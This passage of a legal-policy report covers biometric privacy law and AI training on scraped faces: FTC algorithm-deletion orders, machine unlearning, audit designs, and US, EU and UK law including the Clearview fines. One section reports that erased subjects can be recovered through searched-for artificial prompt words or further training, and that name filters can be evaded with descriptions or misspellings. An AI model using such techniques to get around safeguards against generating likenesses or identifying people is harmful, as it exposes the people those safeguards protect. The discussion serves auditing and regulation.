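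The FTC finalized the settlement by a 4–0 vote in May 2021. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, who reasoned that because the FTC makes companies give up money from deceptive sales, it should also make them give up algorithms built on deceptively obtained data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC had already done something similar in 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data. But it had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology built on improperly obtained data, which is why Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". He regretted that it included no fine, which the FTC generally cannot impose for a first violation of Section 5.

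The order probably had less effect on Everalbum than it seems. The company had shut down Ever in 2020 and later renamed itself Paravision. In its compliance report, Paravision told the FTC that the software it was selling had not been trained on any Ever data. It said it used public datasets, pictures of employees who had consented in writing, and pictures from suppliers who had promised to get consent. Public datasets can consist of photographs of strangers from the web, as IBM's did, and the order did not stop Paravision from using such datasets.

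Lynette Walton, an Ever user in Illinois, had already sued under BIPA. In *Walton v. Everalbum, Inc* (2020), she claimed that the company had broken the law's rules on retention, consent and profit, and sought $5,000 per violation and an order to destroy the biometric data. The case settled by February 2021 without a ruling on whether BIPA covers training. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges biometric privacy violations from face recognition algorithm training* had called this doubtful, because training does not identify anyone. Walton may have had a better claim over the grouping feature, which Everalbum ran on Illinois users' photographs for 15 months before asking their permission.

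### Rite Aid, OkCupid and the FTC's retreat

In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairly using face recognition software that flagged customers as suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans the chain from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the customer photographs and videos it had used, along with any models derived even partly from them.

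Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received the pictures or models, tell them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. This is useful because companies in AI development often pass data and models to one another. But the duty falls mainly on Rite Aid, and it is unclear what the FTC could do to a recipient that ignored the instruction. The order also does not clearly cover software that a vendor had trained on other people's pictures, even if Rite Aid used that software on its customers.

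By 2026 the FTC was asking for much less. In March of that year it alleged that the dating site OkCupid had given nearly three million user photographs to an outside company in 2014 without telling the users. The company was Clarifai, a face recognition developer in which OkCupid's founders had invested. For 20 years, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misleading people about privacy. It does not require them to pay or delete anything.

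Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, deleted the photographs and the models anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the photographs. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it may have benefited from them for years.

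On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026) read this as a sign that the agency may abandon these remedies, in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. The Trump administration also told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

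The FTC's legal power to demand model deletion is also uncertain. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the agency can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not order. Everalbum, Rite Aid and OkCupid all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced a company to destroy a model.

### Why a model has no entry to delete

Journalists and lawyers have extended the idea of deleting models to larger systems. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* gives the example of a large language model trained on improperly obtained data. Everalbum's models only matched faces, whereas a general-purpose model also writes, translates and programs. Destroying it because some of its training pictures were unlawfully obtained would deprive its users of those abilities. A more proportionate order would remove only the wronged people's data from the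 model.

Clearview can easily delete a woman's entries from its database without affecting anyone else's. In a trained model, her pictures have slightly changed the same weights that every other picture has changed, so their effect is harder to remove.

A hypothetical model has one weight, which starts at 0. For each training picture, the software moves the weight halfway toward that picture's value. The woman's picture comes first, with the value 8, followed by two others with the values 4 and 6.

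| | With her picture | Without her picture |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After her picture (8) | 4 | – |
| After the next picture (4) | 4 | 2 |
| After the last picture (6) | 5 | 4 |

Her picture moved the weight by 4 when the model trained on it. Later training undid most of that change, so subtracting 4 at the end would leave the weight at 1, whereas a model trained without the picture would have ended at 4. With one weight, the remaining effect is easy to calculate. In a real model, each picture's effect depends on all the other weights when the model trains on it, so the only sure way to remove that effect is to train again without the picture.

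Retraining a large model costs millions of dollars. At $5 million a run, a developer that retrained every month to honor deletion requests would spend $60 million a year. It could instead leave a person's data out of the next model it was already going to train, at little extra cost, but the current model would stay in use until then.

In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that removes data with less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. This works less well for someone with many pictures. If 20 pictures of her are spread at random across 20 parts, about 13 of the 20 models would need retraining on average. The developer could put all her pictures in one part, but it would first need to know which pictures show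 her, and finding them by face matching raises the question of consent under BIPA again. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which is a serious drawback for image generators.

### Machine unlearning and filters

Machine unlearning usually means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published a method for image generators that adjusts the weights until the model responds to a chosen name or subject much as if the user had not mentioned it. The developer needs only the name, not the training pictures. Afterward, an ordinary request for that person no longer produces their likeness, and the model can still generate most other things.

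The altered model may still be able to draw the erased subject, though. In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues tested several such methods and recovered the supposedly erased subjects without changing the model's weights, by searching for an artificial word that made the model draw them. In 2024 Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a model could relearn an erased subject when they trained it further on unrelated pictures, which matters for models that people download and adapt.

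Erasing a person by name also requires knowing every name the model links to them. A developer that erased "Thandiwe Newton" might leave "Thandie Newton", the older spelling of the actor's name. A model usually can't draw an ordinary Illinois resident from her name, so there is nothing to erase. Unlearning therefore helps celebrities most, and they also have the strongest claims under publicity law.

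An output filter blocks certain requests or results without changing the model, as Clearview's opt-out form does for searches. A filter on names takes little computing power, but users can get around it with a description or a misspelling. A filter on faces has to scan every picture it checks, including real photographs of people who have not agreed to be scanned. Filters also work only on the developer's own service, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

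### Three orders for a general-purpose model

A judge or regulator who did not want to destroy a general-purpose model could try to control what goes into it or what it does for users.

| Order | Can outsiders test the product? | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train on scraped faces | Hardly | The training data, its sources and the filtering code |
| Do not name private people in pictures | Yes | Volunteers, and access to the full product |
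| Do not make a person's likeness without consent | Partly | A way to tell whether consent is real |

**No training on scraped faces.** An inspector can rarely tell from a finished model whether a particular picture was in its training data. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that even the weights cannot settle this, since different datasets can lead to the same weights. The inspector would need records, and the order should specify which ones the developer must keep. The sworn statements in the Everalbum case are weaker evidence than such records, because they show only what the company was willing to swear to.

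An auditor with the records could run a second face detector over a sample of the pictures, as researchers did with CommonPool. They found missed faces in almost 1% of their sample, so an order that allowed no faces would be impossible to obey. A limit of, say, 0.1% would be strict but testable. The developer would have to keep its training pictures for the audit, which conflicts with any order to delete them.

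To check that a product does not name private people, an auditor could recruit 1,000 volunteers whose captioned pictures are online. The auditor would take new portraits of them against a blank wall, so that the background gives no clues, and ask the product who they are. If the product named nobody, the auditor could be 95% confident that it names fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such people. It could still name up to about 3,000 in a million, so a large service would need a larger test.

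The auditor should also try to trick the product into identifying someone, because a refusal does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The order would have to cover the tools a model can use as well as its weights, because a model that cannot recognize anyone could still send the photograph to a face search engine and report the result.

**No likeness without consent.** It is simple to test requests by name. The auditor asks for pictures of each volunteer, then has people and a face-matching network compare the results with real photographs. But most products would pass this test for most people even without a safeguard. The greater risk is that a user uploads a photograph of an ex-partner and asks for a new scene. The auditor can test whether the product carries out the request, but the company cannot easily tell that user from one who has the person's permission. It could compare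 the photograph with a selfie to check whether the user is the person shown, but that would mean scanning both faces.

A narrower order could forbid features that let users use other people's pictures without asking them, as Meta's Muse Image did with Instagram accounts. Anyone with two accounts could check whether the company complied.

BIPA gives a judge the best grounds for a fourth kind of order, one that bars a company from computing facial vectors without a release, because the act forbids doing so. A ban on naming people would fit the act's purpose if the product identified them by scanning their faces. A ban on all training with scraped photographs of faces would go beyond the act, which excludes photographs. A developer could still agree to such a ban in a settlement, just as Clearview agreed not to provide its service to the Illinois police.

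## Other laws that reach scraped faces

BIPA gives a judge little basis for stopping a company from training on scraped photographs, so people who object to the training itself have to look to other laws. BIPA probably does not reach a developer that copies millions of portraits from public websites and trains an image generator on them without ever computing a facial vector. It probably would if the developer also ran face matching on the pictures to identify the people in them, and did enough of the work in Illinois. Most other American laws treat developers the same way or more leniently. European data protection law covers the training with or without face matching, though it often allows it.

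### Texas and its exemption for AI training

Texas's Business and Commerce Code defines a biometric identifier almost as BIPA does, but it covers a "record of hand or face geometry" instead of a scan. A company that captures one for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get their consent, which does not have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

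In July 2024 Meta settled with Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton for $1.4 billion over Tag Suggestions, the Facebook feature that had already cost it $650 million in Illinois. In May 2025 Google settled with Paxton for $1.375 billion over face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. Meta's payment comes to about $45 for each of the state's 31 million residents, close to the $51 per resident that Facebook paid in Illinois. A public official can therefore recover as much from a company as a class action can. But the money goes to the state, and a Texan whose face a company has scanned can do nothing if the attorney general ignores her complaint.

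In 2025 the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act amended the state's biometric privacy statute, effective January 1, 2026. Under one amendment, a company may not assume that a person was informed and gave consent just because their picture is on the internet, unless they made it public themselves. This helps someone whose friend posted the picture. A company that scans a selfie will argue that posting it counted as consent, although the amendment does not quite say so. The distinction may be hard to apply because scrapers often cannot tell who posted a picture.

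A second amendment, which matters more to developers, exempts "the training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" involved in developing or offering AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". Under subsection (f), a company that captures biometric identifiers for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose is again subject to the rules on possession and destruction, and to the penalties.

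| What the developer does | Is it exempt in Texas? |
|---|---|
| Trains an image generator without facial vectors | It needs no exemption, because it captures no biometric identifier |
| Computes facial vectors to remove repeated faces from its data | Yes |
| Computes facial vectors to find pictures of particular people | Doubtful, because this identifies specific individuals |
| Sells the trained model as a tool for naming strangers | No, unless the tool is for fighting crime |
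| Reuses vectors from training to tag people in a photo app | No |

The third row is uncertain because the amendment refers to "a system" without specifying which one. A developer would argue that only the finished product counts, and that an image generator does not identify anybody. The attorney general could answer that the face-matching software used to check the data is also a system, and that its purpose was to identify people. The same ambiguity affects general-purpose models. A user who asks a chatbot to name a stranger in a photograph is using a system to identify a specific individual, but the developer may have forbidden it.

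A third amendment exempts AI developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate illegal activity, even if the AI is used to identify people. A face search engine for the police, such as Clearview's, closely fits that description, and software that flags suspected shoplifters might too. Texas therefore treats image generators about as leniently as Illinois does and appears to be far more lenient toward Clearview.

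The Texas Legislature also restricted government agencies, which BIPA does not cover. A Texas agency may not develop or deploy AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from pictures gathered online, without that person's consent. The rule applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has under the Constitution or another law, so it probably adds little protection.

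Illinois has not followed Texas. Its 2024 amendment to BIPA changed the rules on signatures and repeated scans but did not address AI training. The same year, Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act to cover unauthorized digital replicas of people in recordings and audiovisual works. That amendment concerns how people use a model's output, so a developer who trains on a portrait and never reproduces the person has not violated it.

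### Washington and Colorado

Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes photographs, recordings and "data generated therefrom" from its definition of a biometric identifier, so a facial vector computed from a scraped picture doesn't count as one. Google made essentially the same argument about BIPA, that data computed from a photograph fall outside the law, but Judge Chang rejected it that same year. Only Washington's attorney general can enforce the state's law.

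In 2023 Washington passed a much broader law, the My Health My Data Act, which requires consent before a company collects health data beyond what it needs to provide a service the person asked for. The act treats biometric data as health data, and its examples of biometric data include pictures of a face "from which an identifier template can be extracted". Almost any clear portrait fits that description. A resident could therefore argue that a developer collects biometric data by copying her picture, even if nobody extracts a template from it.

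Developers have a good argument that an uncaptioned portrait of a stranger may not qualify as biometric data under Washington's My Health My Data Act. The act defines biometric data as data that is generated by measuring or processing someone's characteristics and that identifies the person, and the examples it lists only illustrate that definition. Courts have barely begun to interpret the act, so the question is open. The act excludes publicly available information, but that exclusion doesn't cover biometric data that a business collected without consent, so a company cannot rely on a picture being public if the picture is itself biometric data. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show an injury to their business or property, which would defeat most claims over a scraped photograph.

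Colorado added biometric rules to its general privacy law in 2024, effective July 2025. Companies need consent to collect biometric identifiers, and the attorney general and local district attorneys enforce the rules. Photographs and data generated from them count as biometric data only if someone uses them for identification. The rules therefore don't cover a developer that trains an image generator, though they probably cover one that checks its training data for particular people.

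### New York's bill

New York came close to passing its own version of BIPA. The state Senate approved Senator John Liu's bill by 41 votes to 20 on June 3, 2026, but it died in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S01422*. FastDemocracy's *A 6031* records that the Assembly's matching bill went back to committee in May. The Senate had also passed an earlier version in 2024, by 43 votes to 18, and the Assembly bill stalled then too, according to Privacy Daily's *NY Biometric Privacy Bills Advance; Age-Verification Legislation Fails* (2025). Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

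The text of the New York State Senate's *Biometric Identifier Privacy Act* (2025) is still worth reading, because its drafters seem to have studied the arguments that companies made in Illinois:

- **Photographs.** The bill excludes photographs but covers data generated from the person shown in one. That would settle the argument Google made in *Rivera*.
- **Identification.** Data count if they can be used for automated recognition of a "known or unknown individual". Meta won *Zellmer* because it could not tell who the man in the picture was, and under this wording that would probably not have saved it.
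- **Geometry.** The definition covers a faceprint or any other biological characteristic usable for recognition. A plaintiff would not have to prove that a neural network measures the shape of a face.
- **Consent.** A company cannot get a written release through a user agreement, so its terms of service would not be enough.

Under the bill, individuals could sue for the same $1,000 or $5,000 as in Illinois, and the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. In a class action, a judge would presume that a company's common practice of collecting biometric data without a release raises common questions. If the company was negligent, scanning the same face again for the same use would not count as a new violation. The bill does not include this limit for reckless or intentional scans.

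The definition would still not cover a developer that trains an image generator without computing anything that could be used to recognize a face. The definition would create more risk for an image-text encoder such as CLIP, which researchers have used to recognize people. A plaintiff in New York could argue that CLIP's vectors are data from a person's face that can be used for recognition. The developer would reply that the vectors also reflect clothes and scenery.

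Clearview has its headquarters in New York, so it would struggle to argue, as it did in Illinois, that its conduct took place elsewhere. But the drafters also copied BIPA's weak points. The bill exempts government contractors while they are working for an agency and "an affiliate of a financial institution that is subject to" federal banking law. Meta is relying on those words about affiliates in the NameTag case to argue that BIPA does not apply to it at all.

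### Proposals in Congress

Congress has never passed a general biometric privacy law. In 2020 Senators Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders proposed a national version of BIPA that would have let individuals sue, but it did not come to a vote. The bill kept BIPA's distinction between photographs and scans.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 goes much further. It would let people sue a company that uses their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without their express prior consent. A developer that trained on a scraped portrait could be liable even if it never computed a facial vector, as long as the portrait counts as personal data. The free-speech argument would be strongest against such a law, and developers that train on scraped pictures would find it nearly impossible to comply. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

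Other proposals would weaken state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing laws regulating AI. An exception for generally applicable laws would probably have protected BIPA, which applies the same rules to fingerprint clocks and neural networks. But a developer sued over facial vectors in its training data could still have argued that the lawsuit regulated its model. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

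In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and BIPA is an awkward target because it predates modern AI and does not mention it. Congress could override BIPA, but the main privacy bill of 2022, which would have displaced most state privacy laws, expressly exempted it.

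### The European ban on scraping for face databases

Of the laws in this section, only the European Union's AI Act was written with companies like Clearview in mind. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the web or security cameras. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

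The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which have to be met:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a face recognition database.
3. The system fills the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The pictures come from the internet or CCTV.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping. Scraping is untargeted if it takes in as much as possible without looking for particular people, and obeying robots.txt does not make it targeted. Looking for pictures of one criminal or of known victims is allowed, but a company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group of people after another until it has everyone. A database is covered if it can be used for face recognition, even if it also has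 other uses. The Commission's example of a banned system closely resembles Clearview's, though it does not name the company. The system copies pictures from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, turns the faces into numbers and compares them with whatever picture a customer uploads.

According to the Commission, the ban does not apply to systems that harvest large numbers of faces to build models that "generate new images about fictitious persons", because those models do not recognize anyone. It also does not apply to collections of faces used to train or test AI if the people in them are not identified.

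The exemption does not quite fit real image generators, because Stable Diffusion can draw Barack Obama as well as invented people. But drawing Obama does not involve recognizing him in a photograph, so the Commission's reason still applies, and such a model is probably outside the ban too. A developer is more likely to fall under the ban if it computes facial vectors from scraped pictures and stores them in a searchable index to see who is in its data. That index can be used for face recognition, and the Commission does not require recognition to be its only purpose. An index of CLIP vectors for whole pictures is harder to classify, because searching it with someone's portrait may bring up other pictures of them.

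These readings are not final, because the guidelines are non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025) and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act may not reach Clearview. The Act applies to systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose results someone uses there, and Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. A French woman whose face Clearview added last month for a customer in Florida may therefore have no claim under the ban. The Commission exempts databases built before February 2025 only if nobody expands them by scraping, and Clearview has kept scraping. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts Clearview's database at more than 60 billion images, three times the 2022 estimate.

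Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises the question of whether European police may use a face database built outside the EU. It also warns that developers who scrape faces for image generators still have to comply with copyright and data protection law. It notes that, as of March 2026, members of the European Parliament had agreed on a text that would add sexual deepfakes made without consent to the list of banned practices. That ban would apply to what a system produces, so it would not stop anyone from training on photographs.

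### The fines against Clearview

European regulators used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against Clearview before the AI Act existed. The GDPR covers any use of information about an identifiable person, including a photograph, and makes no general exception for public information. The UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU.

| Country | Date | Fine |
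|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | about €30 million |

The regulators agreed that Clearview had no lawful basis for collecting the pictures, processed biometric data without meeting the stricter conditions for such data, and did not properly answer people who asked to see or delete their data. The Italian regulator also banned further collection and told Clearview to erase its data on people in Italy.

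Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. The EU fines total about €95 million (roughly $105 million), nearly half of what the class's lawyers thought the company was worth in January 2024. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It may be right in practice, because it has no office or customers in the EU, and American courts do not generally collect fines for foreign governments. Clearview did not file an objection to the decision, and the Dutch regulator says the company therefore cannot appeal. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers.

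URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* raises the same doubt about the British fine, and suggests that a win for the regulator could have little practical effect. The problem is particular to Clearview. Google, Meta and OpenAI have offices, users and revenue in Europe, and GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, so they cannot ignore a regulator as Clearview has. The law that failed to stop Clearview could therefore work better against companies that train image models.

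### The British appeal

Clearview contested the British fine, and the dispute over the regulator's jurisdiction has taken more than four years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found in 2022 that Clearview had broken rules on fairness, legal basis, biometric data, notice, people's rights and risk assessment. No tribunal has yet ruled on those findings, because the appeals have all been about jurisdiction.

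Clearview had British customers only during a trial from June 2019 to March 2020, when they ran 721 searches. The British regulator therefore relied on a rule that covers foreign companies whose use of data is related to monitoring the behavior of people in the country. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal read that rule broadly, holding that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing their data for possible later profiling, even if nobody is watching. The rule also covers companies whose work is related to monitoring by someone else, such as their customers. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

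Clearview took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, notes that it concerns the reach of both the EU and the British versions of the law. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator. They lead to a chain of questions:

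1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behavior? If so, according to Privacy International, the appeal fails.
2. If not, is its work related to monitoring that its customers do? If not, the regulator had no power to act.
3. If it is, does the work escape the law because the customers are foreign governments?

On the third question, Privacy International argued that only governments can claim state immunity, and that Clearview does not claim it for its own activities. That seems right, because Clearview scans most faces before any police force asks about them. This timing also weakens its claim to the contractor exemption in Illinois. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

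*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also told the court an order to delete data could end its business. The order, which came with the fine, requires Clearview to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it has. The claim is believable because Clearview mostly doesn't know where the people in its pictures live. It estimated in January 2022 that 2% of its images carried location data. If British residents appear in 1% of 20 billion images, or 200 million, about 4 million of those would have location data, some of it from holidays abroad. Clearview could find more by checking British web addresses and profile text, but it could be sure of deleting the rest only by deleting the whole database.

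The argument has little bearing on whether the regulator had the power to act. Clearview created the difficulty by collecting pictures of people without asking who they were. A regulator can also limit an order to reasonable steps, such as a filter for British pictures like the one Clearview applies to Illinois. That would leave most British faces in the database, so the regulator would have to choose between an order Clearview can obey and one that protects most people.

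### Training on public photographs under data protection law

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, so a developer that scrapes portraits needs a lawful basis even if it never measures a face. It cannot realistically get consent, so it will rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. It has to show that:

- it has a lawful and specific purpose, such as building an image generator;
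- it needs these data for that purpose;
- its interest is not outweighed by the interests of the people pictured, including what they could reasonably expect.

Clearview fails the balancing step because its product lets strangers find and follow people who had no idea they were in its database. An image generator usually has much less effect on any one person in its training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training AI, depending on the case. The ICO took a similar view of scraping for generative AI that month.

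In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, partly because users could object and could make their posts private. The ruling gives scrapers weaker support, because most of the people whose photographs they collect have no account with them and get no warning. A person who appears in a friend's public Instagram photograph is in the same position.

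A much stricter rule applies to facial vectors. A company that processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely needs explicit consent or one of a few other justifications. One justification covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A company could argue that a selfie qualifies, but posting a picture is not the same as publishing a facial vector, and under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, posting one's face on social media is not consent to a face database. Texas's amendment may lead to the opposite result for pictures people post themselves.

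Under the GDPR, a developer has a fairly good defense for training an image generator and a poor one for face matching. It must still tell the public what it is doing, usually through a general notice since it can't write to everyone, and deal with people who object. BIPA does not impose these duties on anyone who merely holds photographs. The European Data Protection Board also said that a regulator could order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. That would go further than any order a judge has made under BIPA.

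British regulators have so far preferred to persuade AI developers. *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that in October 2026 ten leading developers of foundation models made or promised changes to their data protection practices after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) intervened. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit to abide by* (Burt, 2026) reports that the regulator is also examining the risks of AI agents. The developers' commitments may change how future models are trained, but they do not determine whether it was lawful to include the portraits already in training sets.

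### The laws compared

The last column applies each law to a developer that trains an image generator on scraped portraits.

| Law | Trigger | Who enforces it | Reach over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA, Illinois | Collecting a face scan without a written release | The people scanned | Only if the developer scans faces |
| Texas biometric statute | Capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose without consent | Attorney general | Exempt unless a system is used to identify someone |
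| Washington, 2017 law | Putting biometric identifiers into a database without notice or consent | Attorney general | None for data taken from photographs |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Collecting biometric data without consent | Attorney general, and people who lost money or property | Possible, but untested |
| Colorado Privacy Act, biometric rules | Collecting biometric identifiers without consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | Only if the developer uses the data to identify people |
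| New York S.1422A (not passed) | Collecting data that can recognize a face without a written release | Attorney general and individuals | Only if training produces such data, which an encoder might |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not passed) | Training AI on personal data without express consent | Individuals | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(e) | Untargeted scraping for a face recognition database | National authorities | None, unless the developer builds a searchable face index |
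| GDPR, EU and UK | Any use of data about an identifiable person | Regulators and individuals | Yes, but often allowed as a legitimate interest |
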